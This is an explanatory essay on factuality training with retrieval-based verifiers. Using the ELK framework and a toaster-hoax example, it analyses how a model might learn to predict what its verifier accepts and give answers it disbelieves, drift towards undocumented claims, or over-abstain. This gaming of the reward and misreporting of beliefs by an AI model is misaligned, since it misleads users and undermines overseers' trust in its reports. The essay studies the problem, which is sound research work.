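# When a model rewarded by a retrieval-based verifier learns to predict the verifier instead of reporting what it believes

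## The human simulator problem and rewards from retrieval-based verifiers

Large language models often state falsehoods in the same fluent tone as facts. One remedy is to reward a model during training for answers that pass a retrieval-based verifier, a program that fetches documents about a response and has a second language model judge the response against them. Such training makes accepted answers more common, but it may not make the model more honest, since the model can earn the same reward in two ways. It can give the answer it considers most probable, or it can predict what the verifier would accept and give that.

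Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this worry before these verifiers existed, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its trainers cannot check.

### The SmartVault

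The report's example is a building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and too many moving parts for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a neural network that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage to expect afterwards. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out those whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of the sequences are too intricate for a person to follow. One may keep the diamond safe while another lets a thief take it and leaves a convincing picture in front of the lens, and both produce the same footage.

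But the predictor must somehow represent the difference, because it could hardly forecast what a camera shows after tampering without representing the tampering. To let the owner ask about it, Christiano and colleagues attach a second output to the network, the reporter, which draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To train the reporter, people need questions whose answers they know. They get these by letting a weak AI, whose attempts at tampering are obvious on camera, run the vault and then labeling what happened. Training then adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels.

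Two very different reporters would match them. The report illustrates this by treating both the predictor and the human as reasoning with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's has a single variable for where the diamond is. The *direct translator* computes the human's variable from the predictor's by searching the positions for the diamond and reporting its location. Its answer is what the human should believe given everything the predictor has inferred. The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions and repeats the inference a person would make from them, so its answer is what the human would believe after seeing the video.

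If the people labelling the training questions make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers to them, so the training data don't favour either one. If the people do make mistakes, the data favour the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes. The reporters give different answers later, when a stronger AI runs the vault. Suppose it finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows, and the diamond is gone but the footage shows it in place. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes". The human simulator's answer lets the system keep choosing plans that fool the camera.

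### A question about toasters

Retrieval-based training replaces the human labeller with a program. The question of who invented the electric toaster shows how this works. No single person invented it. Various people and companies contributed the parts of the modern appliance between 1890 and 1920, and Charles Strite patented the pop-up version in 1921. But in February 2012 a British student edited an online encyclopaedia to credit Alan MacMasters, who had supposedly built the first electric toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. The hoax lasted more than a decade and, according to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, fooled newspapers, teachers and officials. Editors of the encyclopaedia then cited the newspapers as evidence. A search for the toaster's inventor in 2020 would have returned many documents naming MacMasters, whereas the same search today returns documents exposing the hoax.

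In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters, using rewards from a retrieval-based verifier. The model first writes several responses to the same question from memory, without seeing the documents the verifier will check them against.

Chen and colleagues searched the web in advance and stored up to ten pages for each question. For each response, a keyword-matching program selects the eight passages from these pages that most resemble it. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then reads the question, the response and the passages together and looks for contradictions. The reward is one if it finds none and zero if it finds any, though other verifiers use other rules. Chen and colleagues accurately call their reward "a proxy for true factual correctness", since it measures whether Qwen3-32B judges the response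 to be consistent with the retrieved passages.

The last step is to update the policy, the model's rule for turning questions into responses. The method that Chen and colleagues use, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scores each response against the others written for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ out of $n$. The update makes responses with a positive score $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative score less likely. Suppose the model writes eight responses about the toaster. Six name MacMasters as the inventor, and two deny that there was a single inventor. With today's documents, the two correct responses receive the reward and score about +1.73 each, while the other six score −0.58 each. With the documents of 2020, the six receive the reward and score +0.58 each, while the two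 correct responses score −1.73 each. The responses and the history of the toaster are the same in both cases, so the difference in passages alone reverses which answer the update makes more likely.

### The KL penalty

Left to itself, this procedure would push the model towards whatever pleases the verifier, at any cost to its other abilities. The training objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the starting model:

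$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the question, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities for responses differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Chen and colleagues found that with a $\beta$ of 0.001, the model could get its reward by giving short, uninformative answers that contained little to contradict. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 made the answers informative again.

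It is tempting to regard the KL penalty as a protection for honesty too, on the theory that a model which starts out honest will stay close to its honest beginnings. The algebra gives this limited support. The policy that exactly maximises the objective assigns each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so their relative odds stay as they were in the starting model. The penalty therefore preserves the model's original preference between the honest answer and another answer when the verifier accepts both. If the verifier accepts only the other answer, a $\beta$ of 0.001 multiplies the odds against the honest one by $e^{1000}$, which outweighs any plausible starting preference. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum (Chen and colleagues halt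 theirs if the model loses more than a tenth of its score on any test of general ability), so the model may still give the honest answer in practice. If it does, that is because training ended early or the starting model strongly favoured that answer, since nothing in the objective refers to what the model believes.

### Truthfulness, honesty and the evaluation simulator

The argument needs a firm distinction between what is true and what a model believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, supply one. Let a question ask for the value of some variable $Y$, such as the inventor of the toaster. An answer $y$ is *truthful* if $Y$ really has the value $y$. It is *honest* if $y$ is the value that the agent itself considers most probable, that is, if for every alternative $\hat{y}$

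$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathrm{obs}) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathrm{obs}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}^A$ is the agent's own model of the world and "obs" is whatever the agent has observed.

Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, and when they err, the referee repeats their call and is honest but wrong. A second referee has linesmen who never err, but he is convinced that someone has bribed them and overrules a correct report. He is also honest but wrong, this time because of his understanding of the world rather than his information. A schoolteacher who credited MacMasters with the toaster in 2015 was in the first referee's position, as is a language model that repeats the hoax after absorbing it from its training text.

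Under this definition, an honest model states its best guess but doesn't have to say how confident it is. A model that thinks there is a 55% chance that MacMasters invented the toaster, and says without qualification that he did, counts as honest. Some readers will find this lenient, but Friedl and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that language models mostly make plain assertions and seldom report probabilities.

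The referee example also illustrates why one might expect a reward for factual accuracy to produce honesty. Suppose an infallible reviewer checks every call on video after the match, and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one. His best strategy is to honestly call what he thinks most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong and lose the bonus. If the reviewer is fallible, however, the bonus goes to calls the reviewer will endorse, and a referee who knows the reviewer's habits may do better by predicting the reviewer's decisions than by reporting what he thinks he saw.

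An agent that adopts this strategy is what Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*: it gives the answer that its evaluator considers most probable. The human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person. The general term is needed here because the evaluator is a program with a pile of web pages, and its errors need not resemble a person's. (The theorems in the paper concern when training must produce an evaluation simulator and when it merely may.)

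By definition, an answer's honesty depends only on the answer and the agent's belief, not on how the agent arrived at the answer. An evaluation simulator therefore gives honest answers whenever its own best guess matches the evaluator's, which may be nearly always. It is dishonest as a policy because of the cases where the two guesses differ. Finding that a thousand answers on well-documented subjects are all sincere doesn't help determine which of the two policies produced them.

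### How the two settings correspond

| SmartVault | Training with a retrieval-based verifier | The toaster question |
|---|---|---|
| Camera footage | Retrieved documents | Passages about the history of the toaster |
| Human who judges the footage | Judging model | Qwen3-32B in the loop of Chen and colleagues |
| What the predictor has worked out | What the language model believes | That MacMasters is probably an invention |
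| Events that are plain on camera | Claims within the verifier's reach | The toaster's inventor, with today's documents |
| Tampering that no human could see | Claims that no document settles | The toaster's inventor, with the documents of 2020 |
| Direct translator | Honest policy | "No single person" with either set of documents |
| Human simulator | Evaluation simulator | "MacMasters" with the documents of 2020 |

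The verifier's reach is the set of claims whose truth it can settle with its documents and judging model. A claim can lie beyond that reach because the documents don't cover it or because they are wrong. Wrong documents are more like a tampered camera, since everything looks in order and the verifier gives a confident verdict. Missing coverage is surely much more common, and how a verifier handles it depends on its reward rule.

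Although the model never sees the passages, it can often predict what they say from the question, and so simulate a judgment based on them. For example, a model trained on much of the web can predict that pages about the toaster will name MacMasters.

The newer setting is milder in one respect. The SmartVault's AI can tamper with its own camera, and its search for attractive footage gives it a reason to do so. A language model in the loop described above has some influence over which passages the verifier consults, since the program selects those that resemble the response, but it cannot alter the pages themselves, because Chen and colleagues collected them before training began.

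### One model in place of a predictor and a reporter

The largest difference between the settings, which the table omits, is that factuality training has no separate reporter. ELK, as Christiano and colleagues pose it, concerns a reporter trained on the internals of a predictor that has its own task. In factuality training, a single language model holds the beliefs and makes the claims, and the reward acts on both at once.

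This removes some of the original difficulty. When ARC announced the report, it identified the core problem as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A predictor that represents the world as positions and voltages needs a lot of mapping before it can answer questions about diamonds. A language model learned from human writing and already answers in human terms. It may still have no simple internal representation of "MacMasters is a hoax", but it seems to need less mapping.

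The same training also makes simulation easier, though. The ELK report notes in an appendix that a predictor needs a good model of human behaviour anyway, and that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. A language model is an extreme case, because its training consisted of predicting what people write. The report also says that as such models surpass human abilities, it will become increasingly unclear whether they are explaining what they believe or only predicting what a human would say.

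Factuality training may also change what the model believes. A solution to ELK must leave the predictor about as good at its original task as before, and that task preserves its knowledge, because a network that lost its knowledge of tampering would predict the footage badly. A language model under factuality training has no such second task. If the verifier keeps rewarding the answer "MacMasters", the model may still believe he is fictional and say otherwise, or it may come to believe he was real. In the second case the model is honest but mistaken, and it gives exactly the answers that an evaluation simulator would give.

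In Friedl and colleagues' framing of ELK, which suits this situation, a training strategy turns one agent into another, and the second agent counts as honest if its answers match its own beliefs, whatever the first agent believed. If a model doubted MacMasters before training and names him afterwards, the change in its answers doesn't show whether it now lies about the toaster or has been misinformed.

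## Working out what a given verifier rewards

Whether the honest policy and the evaluation simulator differ on a claim depends on how the verifier treats it. Current reward rules are fairly similar for claims that the documents settle, but they differ sharply for claims that no document mentions, which are common.

### Two reward rules

Chen and colleagues train with a contradiction-only reward, which accepts anything the retrieved documents don't contradict and doesn't penalize omissions. They describe a correct response as one that the evidence supports throughout, but they instruct the judging model to accept information that the documents don't contain.

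Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, built a measure of factuality on a support rule, and other groups later used it as a reward. A language model splits the response into verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state, and skips opinions, advice and fiction. The program then enters each claim into Google as a query and collects up to ten results, and a language model judges whether those results support every part of the claim. The core of the score is factual precision, which Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, write as

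$$P(r) = \frac{S(r)}{|C|},$$

where $C$ is the set of verifiable claims in the response $r$ and $S(r)$ is the number of them that the evidence supports.

Song and colleagues began with three verdicts: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. They found so few contradicted claims that they merged these and the inconclusive ones into one category, "unsupported". As a result, a claim that no page mentions scores the same as a claim that a page refutes.

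One of their examples is the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the search results mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, so the claim counted as unsupported. Under the contradiction-only rule, it would have passed with the same results. The opposite claim, that nobody in Japan saw a stuffed tiger before 1868, would presumably also have counted as unsupported under the first rule and passed under the second, since the results didn't address it either.

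Claims like this one are common. Song and colleagues had three annotators compare 320 claims from model responses with the search results for each. They found 55% of the claims supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive, nearly always because the results did not address part of the claim. A support rule would reward 55% of these claims, while a contradiction-only rule would reward 95% to 97%, depending on how it treated the few claims for which the results conflicted with one another. In the two larger collections that Rajendhran and colleagues used, the automatic version of the measure labelled 32% of claims unsupported in one and 41% in the other.

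There is a reasonable case for either rule. Retrieval often fails, and a rule that requires support then penalizes true claims. Chen and colleagues make this point about a variant of VeriScore that counts uncontradicted claims instead of supported ones. If every retrieved document is irrelevant, all responses earn the same reward under this variant, so the bad retrieval adds no noise. But a contradiction-only rule can also reward fabrications. If a model invents an obscure battle, the search probably won't find a page that contradicts it, because nobody has written about that battle.

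Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by discarding any training question for which they find fewer than three documents. This ensures some evidence for every question, but not for every claim. They also find the documents by searching for a reference answer, so a response that takes a different approach from the reference may well make claims that the stored documents don't cover.

The evidence a verifier can find also depends on how it searches. Rajendhran and colleagues compared searching for each claim with searching for each sentence of the response. Only 17% of the URLs returned by the claim searches also appeared in the sentence search results. Many of the other pages may have carried the same information, but one verifier could still find evidence about a claim that another verifier using the same search engine would miss.

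### The two policies in symbols

Suppose a model assigns probability $b$ to a claim. The honest policy asserts the claim if $b$ is above one half and denies it if $b$ is below. The evaluation simulator gives whichever answer the verifier is more likely to accept.

In Friedl and colleagues' formal version, the evaluator always has a best guess and rewards only the answer that matches it. An actual verifier may accept both a claim and its denial under the contradiction-only rule, or neither under the support rule, so it is more useful to compare the claim's chance of acceptance with its denial's.

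Let $s$ be the chance that the verifier accepts the claim if it is true, and $f$ the chance that it accepts the claim if it is false. The expected acceptance is

$$bs + (1-b)f.$$

The denial is true when the claim is false, which has probability $1-b$. If the same $s$ and $f$ apply to the denial, its expected acceptance is $(1-b)s + bf$. Subtracting this from the first expression gives the claim's advantage over its denial:

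$$\big[bs + (1-b)f\big] - \big[(1-b)s + bf\big] = (2b-1)(s-f).$$

The factor $2b-1$ is positive when the model believes the claim and negative when it doesn't. The factor $s-f$ depends on the verifier. If $s$ exceeds $f$, the answer the model believes earns the higher reward, so the two policies agree. If $s$ equals $f$, both answers earn the same reward. If $f$ exceeds $s$, the answer the model disbelieves earns the higher reward, so the two policies give opposite answers.

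The result extends to questions with many possible answers, such as who invented the toaster. If the model gives an answer probability $p$, that answer's expected acceptance is $f + p(s-f)$. So when $s$ exceeds $f$, the answer the model considers most probable also has the highest expected reward, even if its probability is well below one half.

The formula includes the model's credence, which the verifier can't access, because it gives the average reward over many claims, each of which is either true or false. If the model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the claims it holds with 90% confidence are true, and the average reward for asserting them is the formula's value at $b = 0.9$. If the model is overconfident and only six in ten of those claims are true, the average reward is the formula's value at $b = 0.6$.

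### Within reach, without evidence and misled

The following figures are illustrative, not measurements. In each row the model is 90% confident of a claim.

| Situation | $s$ | $f$ | Claim | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The documents settle the question | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| The documents repeat a popular error | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| No evidence, contradiction-only rule | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
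| No evidence, support rule | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

When the verifier can check the claim, a model's expected reward for giving the answer it believes is about six times that for denying it, even though the verifier errs one time in twenty. The believed answer would still earn more under a considerably worse verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, cites a language model that judged answers to mathematics problems, accepting 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejecting 16.2% of the right ones. That gives an $s$ of about 0.84 and an $f$ of about 0.34. A claim held with 90% confidence would then earn an expected reward of 0.79, and its denial 0.39.

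In the second row, the verifier accepts most false claims and rejects most true ones, because people commonly write the false ones. The model gets three times as much reward for asserting what it disbelieves as for asserting what it believes. To get that extra reward reliably, it would have to distinguish these questions from those in the first row, which it may not be able to do.

The tie in the last two rows doesn't depend on the choice of rule, because a verifier that relies on documents can't separate a claim from its denial when no document bears on either. The rule's designer can only decide how much both should earn. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores each claim from −1 for contradicted to 1 for supported, with 0 for a neutral verdict. It also removes the most relevant evidence and runs the verifier again. If the score barely changes, the verdict probably didn't depend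 on that evidence, and *FARCA* gives the verdict less weight. This should limit the damage when a judging model gives confident verdicts on claims that the documents don't cover, but it gives the model being trained no more reason to report what it believes about those claims.

Gupta and Joshi point out that when all the responses in a group tie, with equal rewards, they give no gradient. If the model writes eight responses about stuffed tigers and all eight pass, they don't change how it writes about stuffed tigers, though training on other questions still can.

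Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, arrive at the same quantity, $s-f$, by studying the learning process itself. They call it $J$, after Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test discriminates. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to some question. In their simplified account of group-relative training, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

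where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive apart from the leading minus sign, so the sign of $J$ settles the direction: wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. Rad and colleagues checked this by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs while artificially corrupting its rewards. Accuracy rose with $J$ above zero and fell with $J$ below it.

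This result concerns truth rather than belief, but it explains how training can favour one answer, which the formula for expected acceptance does not. As long as the model occasionally produces each answer, the updates will shift probability towards the one that passes more often, even if the model never works out what the verifier rewards.

A positive average $J$ for a whole verifier doesn't establish that the reward is safe for honesty, because $J$ can still be negative for some kinds of claim. Suppose that 80% of claims fall in the first row of the table, 15% have no evidence and 5% meet a popular error. The average $J$ is then $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0 + 0.05 \times (-0.7)$, or about 0.69, even though the reward favours the answer the model disbelieves on the 5% of claims that meet a popular error.

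### When a claim and its denial face different odds

The derivation assumed that the verifier treats a claim and its denial alike, and it often won't. Let $s'$ and $f'$ be the chances that it accepts the denial when the denial is true and when it is false. The claim's advantage becomes

$$b(s - f') - (1-b)(s' - f).$$

In the toaster example, the passages retrieved from the 2020 documents name MacMasters whether or not he existed. Suppose the verifier accepts "no single person invented it" 20% of the time and "MacMasters invented it" 90% of the time, whichever is true. The advantage of the correct answer is then −0.7 for every value of $b$. A model therefore gets more reward on average for naming MacMasters whether or not it believes the hoax, but that answer is dishonest only if the model knows the story is a hoax.

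The second row of the table describes a class of questions on which the popular answer tends to be false. It is the right description for auditing a verifier across many questions. For a single well-known myth, the toaster calculation is more accurate.

Support rules are biased against negative statements. Many pages will report that a novelist won a prize, but few will mention that she never did. Suppose the verifier finds support for "she never won it" 30% of the time when it is true and 2% when it is false, and for "she won it" 95% of the time when it is true and 3% when it is false. A model that is 70% sure she never won has an expected reward of 0.22 for saying so and 0.31 for saying she did. With these invented numbers, it would have to be about 78% sure before the honest answer earned more reward. This can happen even when every document is accurate, because documents usually don't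 mention the negative.

### The incentive to abstain

A model can also decline to answer. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty doesn't cover this, because it applies only to answers that give a value for the variable in question, and "I don't know" gives none. Still, a model that claims not to know something it is 90% sure of has not accurately reported its belief.

Let $a$ be the reward for abstaining. When $s$ exceeds $f$, asserting the claim pays better than abstaining only if

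$$b > \frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

No document contradicts "I don't know", so under the contradiction-only rule $a$ is 1. With the first row's values for $s$ and $f$, the threshold is 0.95 divided by 0.9, which is more than 1, so no credence can reach it. The model that is 90% confident earns 0.86 by answering and 1 by abstaining. Abstaining also earns more than answering where there is no evidence (0.97) or repeating a popular error (0.83). Under this rule, abstaining is never worse than answering, and it is strictly better whenever the verifier has any chance of marking the answer as contradicted.

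Chen and colleagues intended some of this, because they wanted a reward that would encourage a model to admit ignorance. The usual reward for short questions gives credit only for correct answers, so a wild guess never scores worse than an admission of ignorance. They argue that the model can most easily raise its reward, without changing much, by keeping its confident answers and abstaining on the others. Under the formula, the gain from abstaining does grow as confidence falls, from 0.14 at 90% confidence to 0.5 at 50%, and their trained models do seem to abstain mostly on questions they would otherwise get wrong.

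But the formula sets no limit on how far the reward pushes the model toward abstaining. Only the KL penalty limits that, and by the algebra given earlier, a reward gap of 0.14 with a $\beta$ of 0.001 multiplies the odds of abstaining by $e^{140}$ at the exact optimum, which real runs don't reach.

Under a support rule, a bare "I don't know" earns nothing. Song and colleagues' full score is zero when the evidence supports no claim at all. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use a reward built on VeriScore:

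$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The second term rewards detail, and the third adds a bonus $\mu$ if a judging model rates the answer $y$ above one from a reference model. An answer without claims scores zero on both factual terms. A single guess scores at least 0.5 on them if the documents support it and zero if they don't, so a guess with any chance of being supported has a higher expected factual score than abstaining.

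In a longer response, the same rule discourages particular claims. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if its chance of support exceeds the share of claims already supported. Suppose nine of a response's ten claims are supported, and the model adds the true but undocumented remark about stuffed tigers, which has a 3% chance of support. Expected precision falls from 0.90 to 0.82. Training on this reward therefore teaches the model to leave out the remark, however sure of it the model is, and to write about something better documented.

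Song and colleagues soften this by combining precision with a measure of recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target $K$ and capped at one. For a response with $S$ supported claims out of $n$, and $S$ no greater than $K$, their combined score simplifies to

$$\frac{2S}{n+K}.$$

A new claim now raises the expected score if its chance of support exceeds half the current score. With nine claims out of ten supported and a $K$ of 20, the score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.3, compared with 0.9 for precision alone. The model can therefore raise its expected score by adding claims that have an even chance of support, but mentioning the tigers still lowers it.

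Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw an extreme case in an early experiment. They asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then offered information on immigration law instead and gave it at length. Nearly all of this was probably true and easy to document. They added the third term to their reward to discourage such answers.

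### Whole responses and claims that interact

The acceptance formulas cover one claim at a time, but Chen and colleagues' verifier gives one verdict on the whole response. If a response makes ten claims and the verifier's judgments of them are independent, its probability of passing is the product of the ten claims' acceptance probabilities. Ten claims within reach, each held with 90% confidence, all pass 22% of the time.

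Replacing five of them with claims that no document covers raises the figure to 40%, even if the model believes the new claims are false. A contradiction-only rule therefore makes undocumented claims safer than checkable claims that the model has any real doubt about, and scoring the response as a whole gives the model a reason to prefer them. The KL penalty discourages this drift, as it does very short answers.

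Scoring whole responses also weakens the signal for honesty on individual claims. If a response contains an error that the verifier is certain to catch, the reward is zero however honest the rest of the response is.

The verdicts are also not independent, because all the claims in a response share the same eight passages. Adding claims on a second topic can push out the passage that would have exposed an error on the first. In such a verifier, the $f$ of a false claim rises with the amount of other material around it. Searching separately for every claim, as Song and colleagues do, avoids this but requires many more searches.

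Splitting a response into claims is also difficult, because the connection between two facts can matter as much as the facts themselves. Song and colleagues give the example of a response stating that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Search results may confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one solidified the other. Under a support rule, a model would score higher by stating the two facts separately and leaving out the connection, even if it believes the connection is real and the user wanted to know about it.

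## Finding the verifier's mistakes in the training data

When the verifier judges a claim correctly, the honest policy and the evaluation simulator get the same reward, so training on more of these claims favors neither policy. When the verifier makes a mistake the model can predict, the simulator gets more reward. Anyone evaluating a training run should therefore look first for predictable mistakes.

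Human mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator in the same way, and Christiano and colleagues note that a single mistake is enough. They set such mistakes aside for most of their report, partly because they saw many plausible ways to reduce the error rate until the training set contained none. An error-free training set is unlikely when a program judges thousands of claims against web pages that nobody has checked.

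They also expected that a method which reliably found the direct translator from perfect data would tolerate a few errors, and this expectation applies better here. A model can fit one mistake by memorising an exception, such as naming MacMasters when asked about the toaster, and still answer honestly everywhere else. A recurring kind of mistake is more worrying because the model can fit it by learning a general rule about what the verifier accepts.

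### Learnable and random mistakes

Friedl and colleagues turn the remark about human mistakes into a theorem. They call an evaluator's mistakes *learnable* if, for some question in training about a variable $Y$,

$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E=y \mid \mathrm{obs}) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y \mid \mathrm{obs}),$$

where $E$ is the answer the evaluator takes to be correct and "obs" is what the agent observes. In words, the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. The probabilities come from the true model of the environment, so the definition concerns what an ideal reasoner with the agent's information could work out.

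Suppose a verifier checks answers against pages saved in 2020, which credit MacMasters with inventing the toaster. A model that has read that this was a hoax has the information to conclude both that he didn't invent it and that the pages will say he did, so it can learn to predict the verifier's mistake. If the model's own reading also stops in 2020, "MacMasters" is probably its best guess about both the truth and the verdict. The verifier is still wrong, but its mistake gives the model no reason to say something it disbelieves.

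Theorem 5.1 of the paper states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. An agent is "robustly capable" if it finds the best policy under every version of the environment that training includes. The reward is one when the agent's answer matches the evaluator's and zero otherwise, so a robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's most probable answer. By an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, such an agent must also have an accurate picture of its environment, so on a question the evaluator misjudges, it gives an answer it doesn't believe.

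The theorem covers almost all environments that meet two conditions. First, the best policy must depend on how the environment works, since otherwise an agent could do well without understanding it. Second, the agent's answer must not influence anything else that affects its reward. The verifier of Chen and colleagues breaks the second condition, because the response helps determine which passages the judging model reads. A capable model would still give the answer most likely to pass, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that the model believed something else. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which is more plausible for a language model than for the SmartVault's predictor.

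Robust capability is the strongest of the assumptions. A real model may never learn the pattern in the verifier's mistakes, or may learn it too late for the remaining training to have much effect. The theorem establishes what behaviour the reward produces in a perfect learner. How close an actual model gets to that behaviour depends on how much reward is at stake and how easily the model can identify the misjudged claims.

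Random mistakes don't have the same effect, because they slow learning without changing which answer earns more. Suppose a verifier reverses its verdict on one claim in five by chance. A model that is sure of a claim passes 80% of the time by asserting it and 20% of the time by denying it. The model can't tell from the question which verdicts will be reversed, so its best guess about the truth is still its best guess about the verdict.

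Friedl and colleagues say only that an agent "may still be incentivised to be honest" by noisy feedback. Their caution is justified because random errors can favour one answer. Suppose the verifier always recognises a true claim but mistakes a random 20% of false claims for true. An honest model that gives a claim a 45% chance of being true would deny it. But the verifier would accept the assertion 56% of the time ($0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.2$) and the denial only 44%. The model can't predict which false claims the verifier will accept, but it can learn that the verifier errs only towards accepting them. A model that predicts the verifier would therefore assert every claim to which it gives a probability between 37.5% and 50%, though an honest model would deny them.

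### What predicting the verifier is worth

Take the earlier acceptance rates for a model that is 90% confident of each claim: 86% for a claim within the verifier's reach and 14% for its denial, against 27% and 83% where the documents repeat a popular error. Now suppose that 95% of the training claims are within reach and 5% meet a popular error. The expected reward per claim is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
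\text{report every belief:}\quad & 0.95 \times 0.86 + 0.05 \times 0.27 = 0.831\\
\text{deny every belief:}\quad & 0.95 \times 0.14 + 0.05 \times 0.83 = 0.175\\
\text{predict the verifier:}\quad & 0.95 \times 0.86 + 0.05 \times 0.83 = 0.859
\end{aligned}
$$

If a model can't tell the two kinds of claim apart, it has to treat them alike, and honest reporting is then a much better choice. Being able to tell them apart lets the model gain another 0.028 per claim by predicting the verifier.

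A model may also have only a hint that a claim belongs to the second kind. If it gives this a probability $r$, the answer it believes has an advantage of $0.8\,(0.9 - 1.6r)$, which becomes negative once $r$ exceeds about 0.56. Since only one claim in twenty is of this kind, a cue would have to be about 24 times as common among these claims as among the others to raise $r$ that far. The word "inventor" in a question is surely too weak a cue. But a model that has learned that a belief is a *common misconception* knows both that it is false and that many pages repeat it, which may well be enough.

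The average gain of 0.028 also understates the pressure on the affected questions, where the answer that agrees with the verifier earns 0.56 more than the honest one. Group-relative training compares responses only within a question, so having few such questions in the training set doesn't weaken the update on each one.

### Foreseeable errors of retrieval-based verifiers

The verifier makes mistakes when the facts have changed since its pages were saved. A model can predict these mistakes from the question, for instance when the question asks who holds an office or a sporting record. Storing the pages before training, as Chen and colleagues do, makes the mistakes more consistent, because the verifier reaches the same wrong verdict from the same outdated page every time the question comes up.

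Repeated misconceptions are harder for a verifier to avoid, since retrieving more pages may only add more copies of the same error. A judging model that counted eight passages naming MacMasters as independent evidence would have been very confident, although all eight came from one hoax.

Sources that openly conflict seem to be less common. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims, and the search results conflicted for about 2% of them. When results conflict, the verdict may depend on which passages rank highest, and a model could partly predict that from how prominent each side of the dispute is online.

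Failed retrieval is much more frequent, and explains most of the 42% of claims in the same sample that were inconclusive. A model can predict many of these failures from how obscure the subject is. But when the retrieved documents don't address a claim, the claim and its denial usually receive about the same reward, so failed retrieval more often gives the model a reason to change the subject than to say something it disbelieves. Misconceptions repeated in the documents can favour the simulator more, even if they are much rarer.

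The judging model can make errors even when the retrieved passages are good. These errors can be frequent, as with the judge of mathematics answers mentioned earlier. If they depend on an answer's style, for example because the judge is more likely to accept a confident tone, the model being trained can exploit them on any question.

A verifier that favors a certain style can still reward the model most for giving the answer it believes. Suppose confident wording raises the acceptance rate of false claims from 5% to 30% and leaves that of true claims at 95%. When worded confidently, a claim the model holds with 90% confidence passes 88.5% of the time, and its denial passes 36.5% of the time. The model still does best to assert what it believes, but the same claim in plainer wording would pass only 86% of the time, so the verifier also rewards the model for sounding surer than it is.

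### Selecting questions by their evidence

Chen and colleagues drop any question with fewer than three retrieved documents, which removes many of the questions on which retrieval fails. This rule doesn't remove popular errors, since a successful hoax has plenty of documents. In the illustrative mixture used earlier, 80% of claims are within reach, 15% have no evidence and 5% meet a popular error. A filter that removed exactly the claims without evidence would raise the share of popular errors from 5% to 5.9% and the average of $s-f$ from 0.69 to 0.81. The verifier would look better by that average, although it would mislead the model on a slightly larger share of the remaining claims.

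Searching for a reference answer, instead of for the question alone, has a similar effect, because the search tends to find pages that support that answer. When the reference is right, this keeps training to questions the verifier can check. But if the reference wrongly names MacMasters, the search will tend to find pages about MacMasters, and the response, the reference and the documents will all agree.

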